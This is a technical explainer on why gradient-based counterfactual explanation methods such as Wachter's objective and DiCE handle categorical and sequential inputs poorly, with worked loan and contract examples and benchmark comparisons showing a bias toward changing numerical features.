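# Why gradient-based counterfactual explanation methods struggle with categorical and sequential inputs

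## What is a gradient-based counterfactual explanation?

A counterfactual explanation is an altered input, close to the original, for which a model gives a different, chosen output. For example, a lender's model might refuse a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year. If the model would have approved the same application with an income of £45,000, that altered application is a counterfactual explanation. The applicant learns that this change alone would have reversed the decision, but learns nothing about the model's weights or layers.

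The loan example comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). With the European Union's data protection law in mind, they argued that counterfactual explanations could help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, without needing to understand how a network with millions of parameters works. They also gave a method for computing counterfactuals that uses the same optimization techniques as neural network training.

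### Wachter's objective

Training a network means adjusting its weights until its predictions fit a fixed set of examples. Wachter and colleagues reversed the roles: they hold the weights fixed and adjust the input. The counterfactual is the solution of

$$\arg\min_{x'}\;\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x_i,x')$$

Here $x_i$ is the original input, $x'$ is the candidate counterfactual, $f_w$ is the trained model with weights $w$, and $y'$ is the output the applicant would like, for instance 1 for approval. The first term is the prediction loss, which is large when the model's score for the candidate is far from $y'$. The second term, $d$, is the distance between the candidate and the original. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the prediction loss relative to the distance. A candidate that doesn't change the decision is useless even if it is close to the original, so in practice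 Wachter and colleagues solve for $x'$, then raise $\lambda$ and solve again until the score is close enough to $y'$.

The software finds $x'$ by gradient descent. At each step it computes the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each entry of $x'$, and moves $x'$ a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Neural network software already computes gradients for training, so the search needs little new code. Wachter and colleagues found that any optimiser able to train the model seemed to work about equally well. They used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes. Because the search can stop at a local minimum rather than the lowest point, they ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result.

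### A case in which the search works

Let income, in units of £10,000, be the only feature, and let the model be logistic:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-4.5)}}$$

The score rises smoothly with income, and the lender approves from a score of 0.5, that is, from £45,000. The applicant, at $x=3$, scores 0.18. Take $y'=1$, the squared difference in income as the distance, $\lambda=20$ and a step size of 0.15. The slope of the loss at a candidate $x'$ is then

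$$40\,\bigl(f(x')-1\bigr)\,f(x')\,\bigl(1-f(x')\bigr) + 2\,(x'-3)$$

where the first part comes from the prediction loss and the second from the distance. Each step moves the income by 0.15 times this slope, in the opposite direction.

| Step | Income before | Score | Slope from prediction | Slope from distance | Income after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £30,000 | 0.18 | −4.88 | 0 | £37,300 |
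| 2 | £37,300 | 0.32 | −5.91 | +1.46 | £44,000 |
| 3 | £44,000 | 0.47 | −5.24 | +2.80 | £47,700 |

After three steps the score is 0.57 and the model approves the loan. If the search continues, it stops near £49,100, where the two slopes cancel. With $\lambda=10$ they would cancel near £43,400, at a score of 0.46, and the applicant would still have no loan, which is why $\lambda$ sometimes has to be raised. Every income along the way is one that somebody could earn, so the model's score at £37,300 is meaningful and the slope there is a reliable guide to the next step.

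### DiCE: several counterfactuals at once

An applicant who cannot raise her income by half gains little from this answer. She might do better with a choice of counterfactuals, one with a higher income, say, and another with a smaller loan. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, extended Wachter's objective for this purpose. Their method, DiCE, searches for a set of $k$ counterfactuals $c_1,\dots,c_k$ together, by minimising

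$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{yloss}\bigl(f(c_i),y\bigr)+\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(c_i,x)-\lambda_2\det(K)$$

where $x$ is the original input and $y$ the desired output. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance the terms. Mothilal and colleagues set them to 0.5 and 1 after trying a grid of values.

The prediction loss is a hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-z\cdot\text{logit}(f(c)))$. The logit is the model's raw output before it becomes a probability, and $z$ is 1 if the desired class is 1 and −1 if it is 0. In the loan example the logit is $x-4.5$, so the hinge loss is 2.5 at £30,000 and 1 at £45,000. It reaches 0 at £55,000, where the score is 0.73, and stays at 0 above that. Mothilal and colleagues preferred it to a squared or absolute loss because those keep falling until the score is exactly 1, long after the decision has changed, and so encourage larger changes to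 the input than necessary.

For continuous features the distance is the average of the changes in the single features, each divided by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

$$\text{dist}(c,x)=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{p=1}^{d}\frac{|c^p-x^p|}{\text{MAD}_p}$$

with $d$ the number of continuous features. To find the MAD, take the median of a feature in the training data, then the median of how far the values lie from it. For incomes of 20, 25, 30, 40 and 90 thousand pounds, the median is 30, the deviations are 10, 5, 0, 10 and 60, and the MAD is 10. A rise of £15,000 then counts as 1.5. Dividing by the MAD puts pounds and years on a common scale, and the one very high income in the list hardly affects it. Wachter and colleagues had used the same weighting, and found that, with absolute rather than squared differences, it gave counterfactuals that changed fewer features.

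The last term rewards diversity through $\det(K)$, the determinant of a matrix of similarities with entries $K_{i,j}=1/(1+\text{dist}(c_i,c_j))$. For two counterfactuals a distance $D$ apart, the diagonal entries are 1, the other two are $1/(1+D)$, and the determinant is $1-1/(1+D)^2$. Identical counterfactuals give 0, a distance of 1 gives 0.75 and a distance of 3 gives about 0.94. Because the term is subtracted, a larger determinant lowers the loss, so the search pushes the counterfactuals apart while the distance term pulls them back towards the applicant.

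People want a counterfactual to change few features, but the loss doesn't include this goal. Mothilal and colleagues left it out because the number of changed features is not a convex function, and gradient descent handles such functions badly. The count is also flat except where it jumps from one whole number to another. After the optimization, DiCE resets continuous features that changed only slightly to their original values, as long as the decision stays changed.

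DiCE's gradient-based search requires a differentiable model, meaning one whose output has a slope with respect to every entry of the input, and the model must stay the same during the search. A neural network or a logistic regression can meet these requirements, but a random forest can't, because its output stays constant over whole regions and then jumps. For such models, DiCE's documentation points to random, genetic and nearest-neighbour searches, which don't use gradients. The input must also be a single vector of fixed length. DiCE's PyTorch code stores each counterfactual as a list of numbers, one for every column of the encoded data, and repeatedly adjusts those numbers without adding or removing columns.

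### Turning labels and events into vectors

Much of what lenders, hospitals and offices record is not numerical. A categorical feature has labels from a finite set as its values, with nothing in between. The usual way to feed one to a network is one-hot encoding, which writes a category as a vector with a 1 in its own place and 0 elsewhere. DiCE's documentation uses the Adult data, taken from the 1994 US census, in which the type of employment has four possible values. One of its rows describes a 29-year-old in private employment who works 38 hours a week. Three of the row's features look like this after encoding:

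| Age | Government | Other/Unknown | Private | Self-Employed | Hours per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 38 |

DiCE also scales the two numerical features to lie between 0 and 1. The row's other six features are categorical, with 27 levels in total. Each level gets its own entry, so the full row becomes a vector of 29 entries.

A learned embedding is the common alternative to one-hot encoding when a feature has many categories. The network keeps a table with one short vector for each category, such as (0.4, −1.1) for private employment, and adjusts these vectors during training along with its other weights. A thousand job titles then don't need a thousand columns, and titles that affect the prediction in similar ways can end up near each other. Only the vectors in the table stand for job titles, even though their entries are ordinary decimal numbers, which seem better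 suited to gradient descent than zeros and ones.

Sequences need one more device. Companies and hospitals keep event logs, which record many runs of a process such as handling a loan application. De Smedt, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2026), in *DIFF-ERO*, define an event as an activity together with its time and the case it belongs to. The ordered list of events in one case is a trace. Their example log has four activities and two traces, the first of which is

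start, review, approve, complete

while the second is just "start, complete". A network with a fixed number of input places cannot take both as they stand. Padding solves this by filling the shorter one up with a symbol that stands for no event, so that it becomes "start, complete, pad, pad". With one-hot encoding each place needs five entries, for the four activities and the padding symbol, and either trace becomes a vector of 20 numbers. Very long traces may lose some of their events instead. Models that predict how a case will end often see only a prefix, the events so far, and *Generating Feasible and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Outcome Prediction of Business Processes* (2024) describes cutting prefixes to a set number of events before they go to the model.

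After these conversions, a table row and a trace are both fixed-length vectors, and the gradient of a differentiable model can be computed with respect to either.

### How researchers judge a counterfactual

Four measures recur in the literature: validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility. Wachter's formulation used the first two. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) point out in *CEL*, a benchmark of 14 methods, that later work added the other two because validity and proximity alone often led to unrealistic results. They also rightly complain that studies define the same measure in different ways.

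Validity is the share of counterfactuals that get the desired output, but papers differ on the denominator. Mothilal and colleagues divide by $k$, the number requested, and count duplicates once. Furman and colleagues describe validity as the success rate of the counterfactuals that a method generates, and measure coverage separately. If a user asks for four counterfactuals and the method returns three different ones, all of which change the decision, validity is 75 per cent on the first definition and 100 per cent on the second. If the search passes through in-between values for a category, only validity measured after rounding, when the category is a real label again, is useful to the applicant.

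Proximity is how close the counterfactual is to the original under a stated distance measure. For numbers, this is usually a sum of differences, perhaps scaled by the MAD. For categories and for the events in a trace, researchers often just count mismatches. In *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints*, Buliga, Di Francescomarino and colleagues (2025) measure the distance between two traces as the share of positions at which their activities differ.

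Sparsity measures how few features or events change, but a higher score means fewer changes under some definitions and more changes under others. One example in DiCE's documentation changes two of the eight features for the 29-year-old from the Adult data. The person moves from private to government employment and from married to single, and the model's prediction changes from low income to high.

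| Definition | Sparsity of this counterfactual | Better score |
|---|---|---|
| Mothilal and colleagues: 1 minus the share of features changed | 0.75 | high |
| Furman and colleagues: share of features changed | 0.25 | low |

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) uses a third convention, defining sparsity as the number of changed features, which is 2 in this case. Lower is again better.

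A counterfactual is plausible if it could occur in the domain. Researchers judge plausibility using either data or rules. Furman and colleagues fit a statistical model to the data and measure how probable the counterfactual is under it. Buliga and colleagues measure the distance to the nearest real trace, but they also give an example that calls for rules. In it, an estate agency's model predicts that a negotiation will fail. One proposed counterfactual puts the manual check of the application before the automatic one and has the customer send documents instead of booking an appointment. All its activities are real, and it differs from the original in only three of eight positions. But it is implausible because the agency never carries out a manual check before the automatic one.

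Neither Wachter's objective nor DiCE's loss has a term for plausibility. Both rely on distance instead, assuming that a small step from a real input leads to another meaningful input. This assumption is harmless for income, but Wachter and colleagues recognised that it does not hold everywhere. They noted that tiny changes to a photograph can make a classifier assign it to an entirely different class, apparently because the altered picture lies slightly outside the space of real images. They concluded that coming from a "possible world" matters at least as much for a counterfactual as being close to the original input. Their own search on law school data had returned fractions for a race variable that could only be 0 or 1. Job titles can't change by small fractions either. In a trace, the nearest real alternative may have one event more or one fewer, and even a sequence of real events may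 break the rules of the process. It is therefore uncertain whether gradient descent can find a usable counterfactual for such inputs.

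## Why does gradient descent fail on a categorical feature?

Wachter and colleagues ran into this problem on the first dataset in their paper. They trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from their undergraduate grade-point average, their law school entrance exam (LSAT) score, and their race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. The gradient search treated race as a number like the other two inputs. With distances scaled by the median absolute deviation, it returned race values of 0.1, 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 for five students, and only 0.0 is a valid code.

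Limiting the variable's range would not solve the problem. In an example on diabetes data, Wachter and colleagues kept each variable within the range seen in the training data. Keeping race between 0 and 1 would rule out a value of 2 but still allow 0.1 and 0.2. Rounding would produce whole numbers, but it would turn 0.49 into 0 and 0.51 into 1, so a difference of 0.02 could decide whether the counterfactual describes a white student or a black one.

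"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" removes race from the gradient search. It holds race at 0 and searches over the other two inputs, then repeats the search with race held at 1. Each search changes only numerical inputs, for which the method works, and the closest result with the right score is the counterfactual. This can give a better answer than rounding. For example, one black student had an LSAT score of 28.5 and a predicted grade well below average. When race could vary freely, the search proposed an LSAT score of 39.3 and a race of 0.2 to reach an average grade. With race held at 0, an LSAT score of 35.8 was enough. Rounding 0.2 to 0 and keeping the rest would have given an LSAT score 3.5 points higher than necessary.

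This requires one run for each value of the feature. Race needs only two runs, but the number multiplies with every added categorical feature. *Counterfactual explanations with one-hot encoded categorical variables*, an example from the open-source explanation library Alibi, uses Adult census data with eight categorical features. They have 9, 7, 4, 9, 6, 5, 2 and 11 values, which makes 1,496,880 combinations. At one second per run, a single explanation would take 17 days. The German-Credit data, on which Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE, has 15 categorical features, which would need 32,768 runs even if each had only two values. Integer programming can search such combinations without trying every one, but the version that Mothilal and colleagues compared with DiCE works only for linear models.

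### DiCE's relaxation, step by step

Computing a gradient takes little computation. One-hot encoding turns the eight features in Alibi's example into 53 columns, and a single backward pass through the network gives the slope for all of them. But *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) notes that Wachter's method treats each feature as continuous, so it does not directly apply to categorical ones. DiCE gets around this with a relaxation, letting each one-hot column take any value between 0 and 1 during the search and converting the columns back into a real category only afterwards.

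Mothilal and colleagues describe the procedure in a few sentences. They treat every one-hot column as a continuous variable, add a penalty that pushes the columns of each feature to sum to 1, and at the end pick the category with the largest entry. The search runs for at most 5,000 steps. DiCE's published PyTorch code shows what happens within each step:

1. The program computes the loss and its slope for every column. Adam then moves the columns, with a default learning rate of 0.05.
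2. It clips every column to its permitted range, which for a one-hot column is 0 to 1.
3. It copies the candidates and rounds the copies. In each categorical feature the largest entry becomes 1 and the others become 0. The candidates themselves stay unrounded.
4. It runs the model on the rounded copies. If all of them get the desired output, it saves them, unless it has already saved a set whose scores lie closer to the decision threshold.
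5. After at least 500 steps, it stops if the loss has settled and all the rounded copies are valid. Otherwise it carries on, up to the limit of 5,000.

When the search ends, the program rounds the candidates themselves. If any of them fails, it uses the saved set instead, if one exists. The TensorFlow version of DiCE follows the same steps with the same defaults.

The penalty does less than one might expect. For a feature with columns $d_1,\dots,d_m$ it is

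$$\bigl(d_1+\dots+d_m-1\bigr)^2$$

Suppose a contract feature is encoded as (1, 0) for temporary and (0, 1) for permanent. The penalty $(d_1+\dots+d_m-1)^2$ is 0 for both of these and 1 for the invalid encodings (0, 0) and (1, 1). But it is also 0 at (0.5, 0.5), a contract that is half temporary and half permanent, and at every other mixture whose entries sum to 1. Its slope, $2(d_1+\dots+d_m-1)$, is the same for every column, so gradient descent on the penalty raises or lowers all the entries equally instead of moving them towards a single category.

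The penalty is also small in practice. DiCE's code multiplies it by 0.1 by default, although Mothilal and colleagues call it high. With that default, a feature whose entries add up to 1.5 adds only 0.025 to the loss. *GradCFA* (Sanderson, Mao and Woo, 2026) still uses this squared penalty, also with Adam, and adds terms for sparsity and plausibility to the loss.

DiCE's distance term for categorical features had to change between paper and code. Mothilal and colleagues define the distance as 0 if the category is the same and 1 if it differs. That suits a finished counterfactual, but gradient descent can't use it as part of a loss, because it jumps to 1 as soon as the columns move at all and stays there. The sparsity term of Sanderson and colleagues, which counts the features that have changed by more than a set amount, is flat in the same way as written. DiCE's code instead adds up the absolute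 changes in the columns, so the mixture (0.65, 0.35) is 0.7 away from a temporary contract and a permanent contract is 2 away. This distance has a slope, and it penalizes a partial change less than a complete one.

Rounding to a single category ignores how much the largest entry exceeds the others. JuliaTrustworthyAI's *Categorical Features*, part of the documentation for a counterfactual package in the Julia programming language, gives an example in which a feature with four categories has the entries 1.0, 1.1, −1.2 and 0. The second entry is the largest by only 0.1, but the result is 0, 1, 0, 0, the same as it would be with a wide margin. The Julia package breaks ties at random. DiCE by default chooses the first tied column, so at (0.5, 0.5) the result depends on the order of the categories.

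### Steps too small to leave a category

Suppose an applicant has a temporary contract, encoded as (1, 0), and the model would approve the loan if the contract were permanent. The slopes point toward a permanent contract, and a step of 0.05 moves the candidate to (0.95, 0.05). If the program then rounds these values, the candidate returns to (1, 0). The next step starts from the same point with the same slopes and is rounded back again, so the search stalls even though every step goes in the right direction.

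To change the contract from temporary to permanent, a single step would have to lift the permanent entry above the temporary one, for instance by raising one and lowering the other by slightly more than 0.5. A higher learning rate could do that, but Adam applies the same rate to the numerical features, which Mothilal and colleagues scale to between 0 and 1. A step of 0.5 could move income across half of its range in the training data, so an accurate search over income needs smaller steps, which are too small to change the contract.

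According to a broader argument, DiCE gets stuck in an endless loop whenever a feature is categorical. For example, a city feature might encode Brisbane as (1, 0) and Sydney as (0, 1). Gradient descent changes Brisbane to something like (0.7, −0.9), but taking the largest entry turns it back into (1, 0). The search repeats these steps without ever finding a counterfactual.

The published code of DiCE works somewhat differently. It would clip the −0.9 to 0 before rounding. More importantly, it rounds only the copies that it tests and leaves the candidates themselves unrounded between steps, unless the user sets the option project_iter, which is 0 by default. The small steps can therefore add up. If Brisbane's entry falls by 0.05 a step and Sydney's rises by 0.05, the candidate stands at (0.45, 0.55) after 11 steps, and its rounded copy is Sydney. The loop also can't be endless, because the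 program stops after at most 5,000 steps.

The numbers in the example are also a problem, because a step from (1, 0) to (0.7, −0.9) lowers Sydney's entry by 0.9 and Brisbane's by only 0.3. The step leads away from Sydney, so returning to Brisbane is correct given the slopes. A search that stalled on the way to Sydney would raise Sydney's entry, but not by enough, as in the contract example.

The argument holds when the program rounds the candidates often and the steps are small. With project_iter set to 5 and steps of 0.05, the candidate gets to (0.75, 0.25) before rounding sends it back to Brisbane. With project_iter set to 20, it can reach Sydney as long as the slopes keep pointing there. Large steps also avoid this problem. JuliaTrustworthyAI's *Handling Data* describes its search as a form of projected gradient descent, a method that normally restores a permitted value after every step.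 Its example uses a linear model with two numerical features and one categorical feature, which has the values X, Y and Z. The search moves from Z to X in five steps, during which the first numerical feature goes from −2.94 to 0.01, an average of 0.59 a step. Moves of that size in the columns for X and Z would be enough to switch the category at once.

Under DiCE's default settings, a user may still see something that resembles the loop. The loss can settle at a point where the rounded copy of the candidate is invalid. DiCE does not stop while the copy is invalid, so it continues to the 5,000th step even though the candidate hardly moves. Unlike in the loop, the candidate has reached a low point of the loss, but that point rounds to the wrong category.

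### A valid mixture that rounds to an invalid category

Let the contract be the only feature, and let the model's logit be

$$\text{logit}=-d_1+5d_2$$

with $d_1$ for temporary and $d_2$ for permanent. A temporary contract scores −1, so the model refuses the loan. A permanent one scores 5, and the model approves it with a wide margin. There is exactly one counterfactual, and it is an easy one to name. The table follows a search that moves each entry by 0.05 a step, with no rounding in between.

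| Steps | Mixture (temporary, permanent) | Logit | Hinge loss | Category after rounding | Logit after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | −1 | 2 | temporary | −1 |
| 4 | (0.80, 0.20) | 0.2 | 0.8 | temporary | −1 |
| 7 | (0.65, 0.35) | 1.1 | 0 | temporary | −1 |
| 11 | (0.45, 0.55) | 2.3 | 0 | permanent | 5 |

After seven steps the model gives the mixture a probability of 0.75, so the hinge loss is 0. The penalty is also 0, because 0.65 and 0.35 sum to 1. Only the distance term remains, and it pulls the candidate back towards the temporary contract. Four more steps would bring the search to a real counterfactual, but they would not reduce any term of the loss. Among mixtures that sum to 1, the loss is lowest at one third permanent, where the hinge loss just reaches 0. With DiCE's default weights, the loss there is 0.17, but it is only 0.12 at (1, 0.4), because the penalty for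 a sum of 1.4 is only 0.016. Rounding turns either point into a temporary contract, so the search returns the applicant's original, refused application.

How general is this? Suppose that the current category has the logit $s_0$ and the alternative has $s_1$, with the other features fixed, the model linear and the entries summing to 1. A mixture with a share $t$ of the alternative then scores $s_0+t(s_1-s_0)$. The hinge loss reaches 0 when this score is 1, that is, at

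$$t=\frac{1-s_0}{s_1-s_0}$$

Rounding picks the alternative only if $t$ is above one half, which requires $s_0+s_1<2$. For the contract, the sum is 4, so the search stops before $t$ reaches one half. If a permanent contract scored 2 instead of 5, the sum would be 1, the search would continue to two thirds permanent, and rounding would give the right answer. A category that favours approval more strongly can therefore be harder to find, because the search reaches approval with a smaller share of it and may stop before one half.

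The hinge loss is partly responsible. Mothilal and colleagues chose it so that the search would not raise income more than necessary. DiCE's code also offers a log loss, which keeps falling as the score rises. If the entries for temporary and permanent had to sum to 1, a search with the log loss and the default distance weight would stop at about 57 per cent permanent, just far enough to round to a permanent contract. But DiCE's default penalty is too weak to enforce that sum, so the lowest point of the loss is near (1, 0.70), which still rounds to a temporary contract. Because the same loss applies to numerical features, the log loss would also push them beyond the point where the decision changes.

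Adam and the test of rounded copies may help the search succeed in a small case like this one. Adam averages recent slopes, so it tends to move past the point where the hinge loss becomes 0. If it also passes the halfway mark, the candidate rounds to a permanent contract, which passes the test, and the program saves that rounded copy even if the candidate later drifts back. The test also helps when a mixture fails but its rounded copy is valid. If two categories score −5 and 1, a mixture with 60 per cent of the second scores −1.4 and fails, but its rounded copy scores 1 and passes. Still, the program can save only categories that the path happens to round to, and the loss does not steer the path towards them.

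With several features, a mixture of contract types can combine with a rise in income to change the decision. Rounding then undoes the change in contract, and the rise in income may be too small to change the decision by itself. If it is large enough, the counterfactual is valid but changes only income. This is one way a feature-type bias could arise, meaning a tendency to change numerical rather than categorical features regardless of their influence.

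Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that gradient-based optimisers tend to get stuck in local optima. If the loss is still above a chosen threshold when the search settles, GradCFA adds random noise to the features that have changed and searches again. This can help when the search has stopped at a poor solution, but it does not address the contract example, where the mixture has no hinge loss and little or no penalty, so its loss may well be below the threshold. The loss is low because the search has solved the relaxed problem, which has a different solution from the real one.

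### Two changes that work only together

In the contract example the slopes at least pointed towards the answer. They can also be zero. Let $a$ be 1 if the applicant has a permanent contract and $b$ be 1 if she has a guarantor, and let the logit be

$$\text{logit}=-1+3ab$$

An applicant with neither a permanent contract nor a guarantor scores −1, and having only one of them leaves her score at −1. With both she scores 2, and the model approves the loan. The slope is $3b$ for the contract ($a$) and $3a$ for the guarantor ($b$), so both slopes are zero at (0, 0). The hinge loss there is 2 and could fall much further, but gradient descent doesn't move because the gradient is zero.

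The result depends heavily on the starting point. By default, DiCE's code starts the first counterfactual exactly at the applicant's own values, where the slopes are zero, and the second 0.01 higher in every column that may vary. At (0.01, 0.01) the two slopes are 0.03, but the distance term pulls each categorical column back with a strength of 0.5 divided by the total number of columns. In a table with only two columns, the pull is 0.25, which is stronger than the slopes, so the candidate returns to the start. In the Adult data, which has 29 columns after DiCE's encoding, the pull is only about 0.017, so the candidate may begin to climb.

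The random starting points that Mothilal and colleagues describe work better. At (0.5, 0.5), for example, the slopes are 1.5. GradCFA, by Sanderson and colleagues, also starts from random values. To keep the number of changes small, however, it later adds noise only to features that differ from the original, so the noise cannot change a category that has returned to its original value.

Random starts help less if the model expresses the same rule in another way. Many networks, including the one in Alibi's example, consist of units that output zero until their input passes a threshold. Such a network could contain

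$$\text{logit}=-1+3\max(0,\,a+b-1)$$

For the four combinations that a real applicant can have, this formula gives the same scores as before: −1, −1, −1 and 2. But its slopes are zero wherever $a+b$ is below 1, which includes DiCE's small offsets and half of all random starting points in the square. A program that tried all four combinations would find the answer under either formula, but with Alibi's eight features it would have to search among 1.5 million.

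### Slopes where there are no data

The two formulas give the same output for every possible applicant, but their slopes differ. This is a general weakness of relaxation. The applicant needs to know what happens after a complete switch to another category, but the gradient at a real category describes what happens after a tiny change towards it, such as to 99.9 per cent temporary and 0.1 per cent permanent.

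For a linear model the small change predicts the large one exactly. In the contract example the slopes of the logit are −1 and 5. A swap lowers the first entry by 1 and raises the second by 1, so the predicted change is 5 + 1 = 6, and the logit does go from −1 to 5. The search failed there because of where it stopped, although its slopes were right. In a network with hidden layers the slopes themselves may mislead. Let $t$ again be the share of a permanent contract, and compare two models:

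$$\text{logit}_A=-1+4t \qquad\qquad \text{logit}_B=-1-2t+6t^2$$

Models A and B both give −1 for a temporary contract and 3 for a permanent one. At $t=0$, the temporary contract, the slope is +4 for model A and −2 for model B. Under model B, gradient descent moves away from the permanent contract because a small step toward it lowers the score. Clipping then keeps the candidate at the temporary contract, where the search started.

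Both models have the same training loss because every row in the training data has $t=0$ or $t=1$. The slope a network learns therefore depends on its architecture, its initial weights and other details of its training. Collecting more data wouldn't help, since the new rows would also contain only real contracts. Income is different because a lender's records contain incomes of £36,000, £37,000 and £38,000, so a model with badly wrong scores in that range would have a higher training loss. Learned embeddings have the same gap as one-hot columns, because the network is trained only on the vectors in its table, never on points between them.

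The slope at a category can still be useful, because networks often vary fairly smoothly between the points they were trained on. Mothilal and colleagues report that DiCE found nearly 100 per cent of the counterfactuals they requested on four datasets with mostly categorical features. Relaxations such as the Gumbel-softmax, which draws nearly one-hot vectors, can also keep the search closer to inputs the model has seen.

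Testing rounded copies also limits the harm. The test runs the model on real categories, so a counterfactual that passes does change the decision, even if the search reached it through doubtful mixtures of categories. But the test cannot correct the direction of the search. If the slopes lead away from the permanent contract, the program never rounds a candidate to that category and so never tests it. The applicant may then receive a more distant counterfactual, or none, when changing one category would have been enough.

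## How often do gradient methods fail on tables, and which features do they avoid?

The strongest evidence that gradient methods do not generally fail on tables comes from DiCE's own developers, Mothilal and colleagues, who found nearly all the counterfactuals they requested on four datasets with many categorical features. Later tests have been less favourable, especially about which features the search changes.

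### DiCE's own experiments

Mothilal and colleagues used data on income, loans, credit risk and bail decisions. COMPAS, the bail dataset, comes from the news organisation ProPublica.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Categorical features | Numerical features | Accuracy of the neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | income above $50,000 | 6 | 2 | 82% |
| LendingClub | repayment of a loan | 4 | 4 | 66% |
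| German-Credit | good or bad credit risk | 15 | 5 | 77% |
| COMPAS | a new offence within two years | 4 | 1 | 67% |

For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer on 80 per cent of the rows. They then took 500 random inputs from the remaining rows and asked for up to ten counterfactuals for each.

DiCE was compared with three simpler gradient searches on the neural networks. SingleCF follows Wachter's method and returns one counterfactual. RandomInitCF repeats that search from several random starting points, and NoDiversityCF uses DiCE's loss without the diversity term. All three could find one valid counterfactual, but their share of valid results, counting duplicates only once, fell as more were requested, while DiCE's share stayed near 100 per cent.

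COMPAS was the hardest dataset. None of the simpler searches could produce more than six counterfactuals for any input. Mothilal and colleagues attribute this to COMPAS having only one numerical feature, the number of prior offences. When a table has several numerical features, searches from different starting points tend to end at slightly different numbers, and each result counts as a new counterfactual. In COMPAS the results can differ only in a count and four categories, and rounding makes many of them identical. A search may therefore achieve high validity on a table with more numerical features while rarely changing a category.

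They also counted how many categorical features differed among the counterfactuals for one input. For the simpler searches, this number stayed close to zero on Adult and LendingClub. RandomInitCF starts from random points, which round to many different categories, so the search must have moved most of them to the same categories. These were probably the applicant's own, since the distance term penalizes moving away from them.

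DiCE's diversity term counteracts this pull. In one published example from the Adult dataset, the input is a single 22-year-old woman who finished high school and works 45 hours a week in a service job. DiCE's four counterfactuals for her change nine categorical values and only five numerical ones in total. One is a self-employed 34-year-old with a doctorate. This is only one example, chosen by the developers, but it shows that the relaxed search can move between categories.

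On the logistic regressions, DiCE also found more of the requested counterfactuals than integer programming, an exact method. On COMPAS, integer programming never found more than four for one input. For the other measures, Mothilal and colleagues averaged only over inputs for which integer programming had found all the requested counterfactuals, so that they compared both methods on the same inputs.

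### Five financial datasets

In *TABCF*, Panagiotou, Heurich and colleagues (2024) compared five methods, each generating a single counterfactual per input. Their own method, also called TABCF, runs gradient descent in the latent space of a generative model, the continuous vectors into which the model encodes its inputs. The others were Wachter's method, DiCE, and two methods that also use a latent space, REVISE and C-CHVAE. Each method had to explain 1,000 unfavourable predictions per dataset. Validity is the share of these 1,000 for which the method found a valid counterfactual, so failed searches lower this share.

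| Dataset | Numerical / categorical features | Wachter | DiCE | REVISE | C-CHVAE | TABCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 8 / 4 | 95% | 99% | 88% | 95% | 100% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 6 / 3 | 94% | 98% | 13% | 96% | 100% |
| Bank Marketing | 7 / 9 | 76% | 87% | 51% | 97% | 100% |
| Credit Default | 14 / 9 | 94% | 98% | 34% | 99% | 100% |
| Adult | 4 / 8 | 99% | 85% | 84% | 99% | 95% |

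DiCE averaged 93 per cent. It did worst on Bank Marketing and Adult, the only two datasets with more categorical than numerical features. Two datasets are too few to establish a pattern, but the other methods found counterfactuals where DiCE failed.

The version of Wachter's method in this test kept every categorical feature at its original value, yet it succeeded on 99 per cent of the Adult inputs. Nearly everyone in the sample could therefore get the higher prediction through changes to the four numerical features alone. So DiCE's failures on 15 per cent of the inputs can't mainly be cases where a category had to change. They would fit a search that partly changes a category and modestly changes the numerical features, then loses the category change in rounding.

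Panagiotou and colleagues also measured the share of features of each type that differed from the original, because validity doesn't measure which features a method changes. On Adult, DiCE changed 78 per cent of the numerical features and 2 per cent of the categorical ones, or about three of the four numerical features in each counterfactual and one categorical feature in every six counterfactuals. Numerical features made up 94 per cent of the features it changed.

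The other datasets show a weaker form of this feature-type bias. The last two columns below are calculated from the published averages. If a method changed the same share of both feature types, its figure there would match the second column.

| Dataset | Numerical share of all features | Categorical features DiCE changed | Numerical features DiCE changed | Numerical share of DiCE's changes | Numerical share of TABCF's changes |
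|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 67% | 18% | 85% | 90% | 87% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 67% | 19% | 89% | 90% | 74% |
| Bank Marketing | 44% | 19% | 85% | 78% | 66% |
| Credit Default | 61% | 31% | 90% | 82% | 80% |
| Adult | 33% | 2% | 78% | 95% | 45% |

DiCE favours numerical features on all five datasets, by far the most strongly on Adult, which is the dataset for which Panagiotou and colleagues show the use of each feature in detail. TABCF uses numerical and categorical features about equally on Adult, but on Lending Club and Credit Default it favours numerical features almost as strongly as DiCE. This conflicts with their conclusion that TABCF has no feature-type bias.

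These averages cover only valid counterfactuals, which makes the methods harder to compare. REVISE succeeded on 13 per cent of the inputs from Give Me Some Credit, so its figures there describe about 130 people, while TABCF's describe all 1,000. Those 130 may well have been the easiest to explain. The problem is smaller for DiCE, whose figures cover about 850 people even on Adult.

### Does rounding explain the bias?

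Panagiotou and colleagues blame the way the other methods handle categories, saying that all of them round the categorical columns after every optimization step. In their example from a DiCE search, a gradient step twice starts to move a seven-category feature away from its current category. Each time, DiCE's penalty for columns that do not sum to 1 rises, and rounding then restores the original category because the step was too small. Numerical features keep their changes, so the search ends up relying on them.

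Rounding after every step would have this effect, but DiCE's published code does this only if the user asks, and its default penalty is small.

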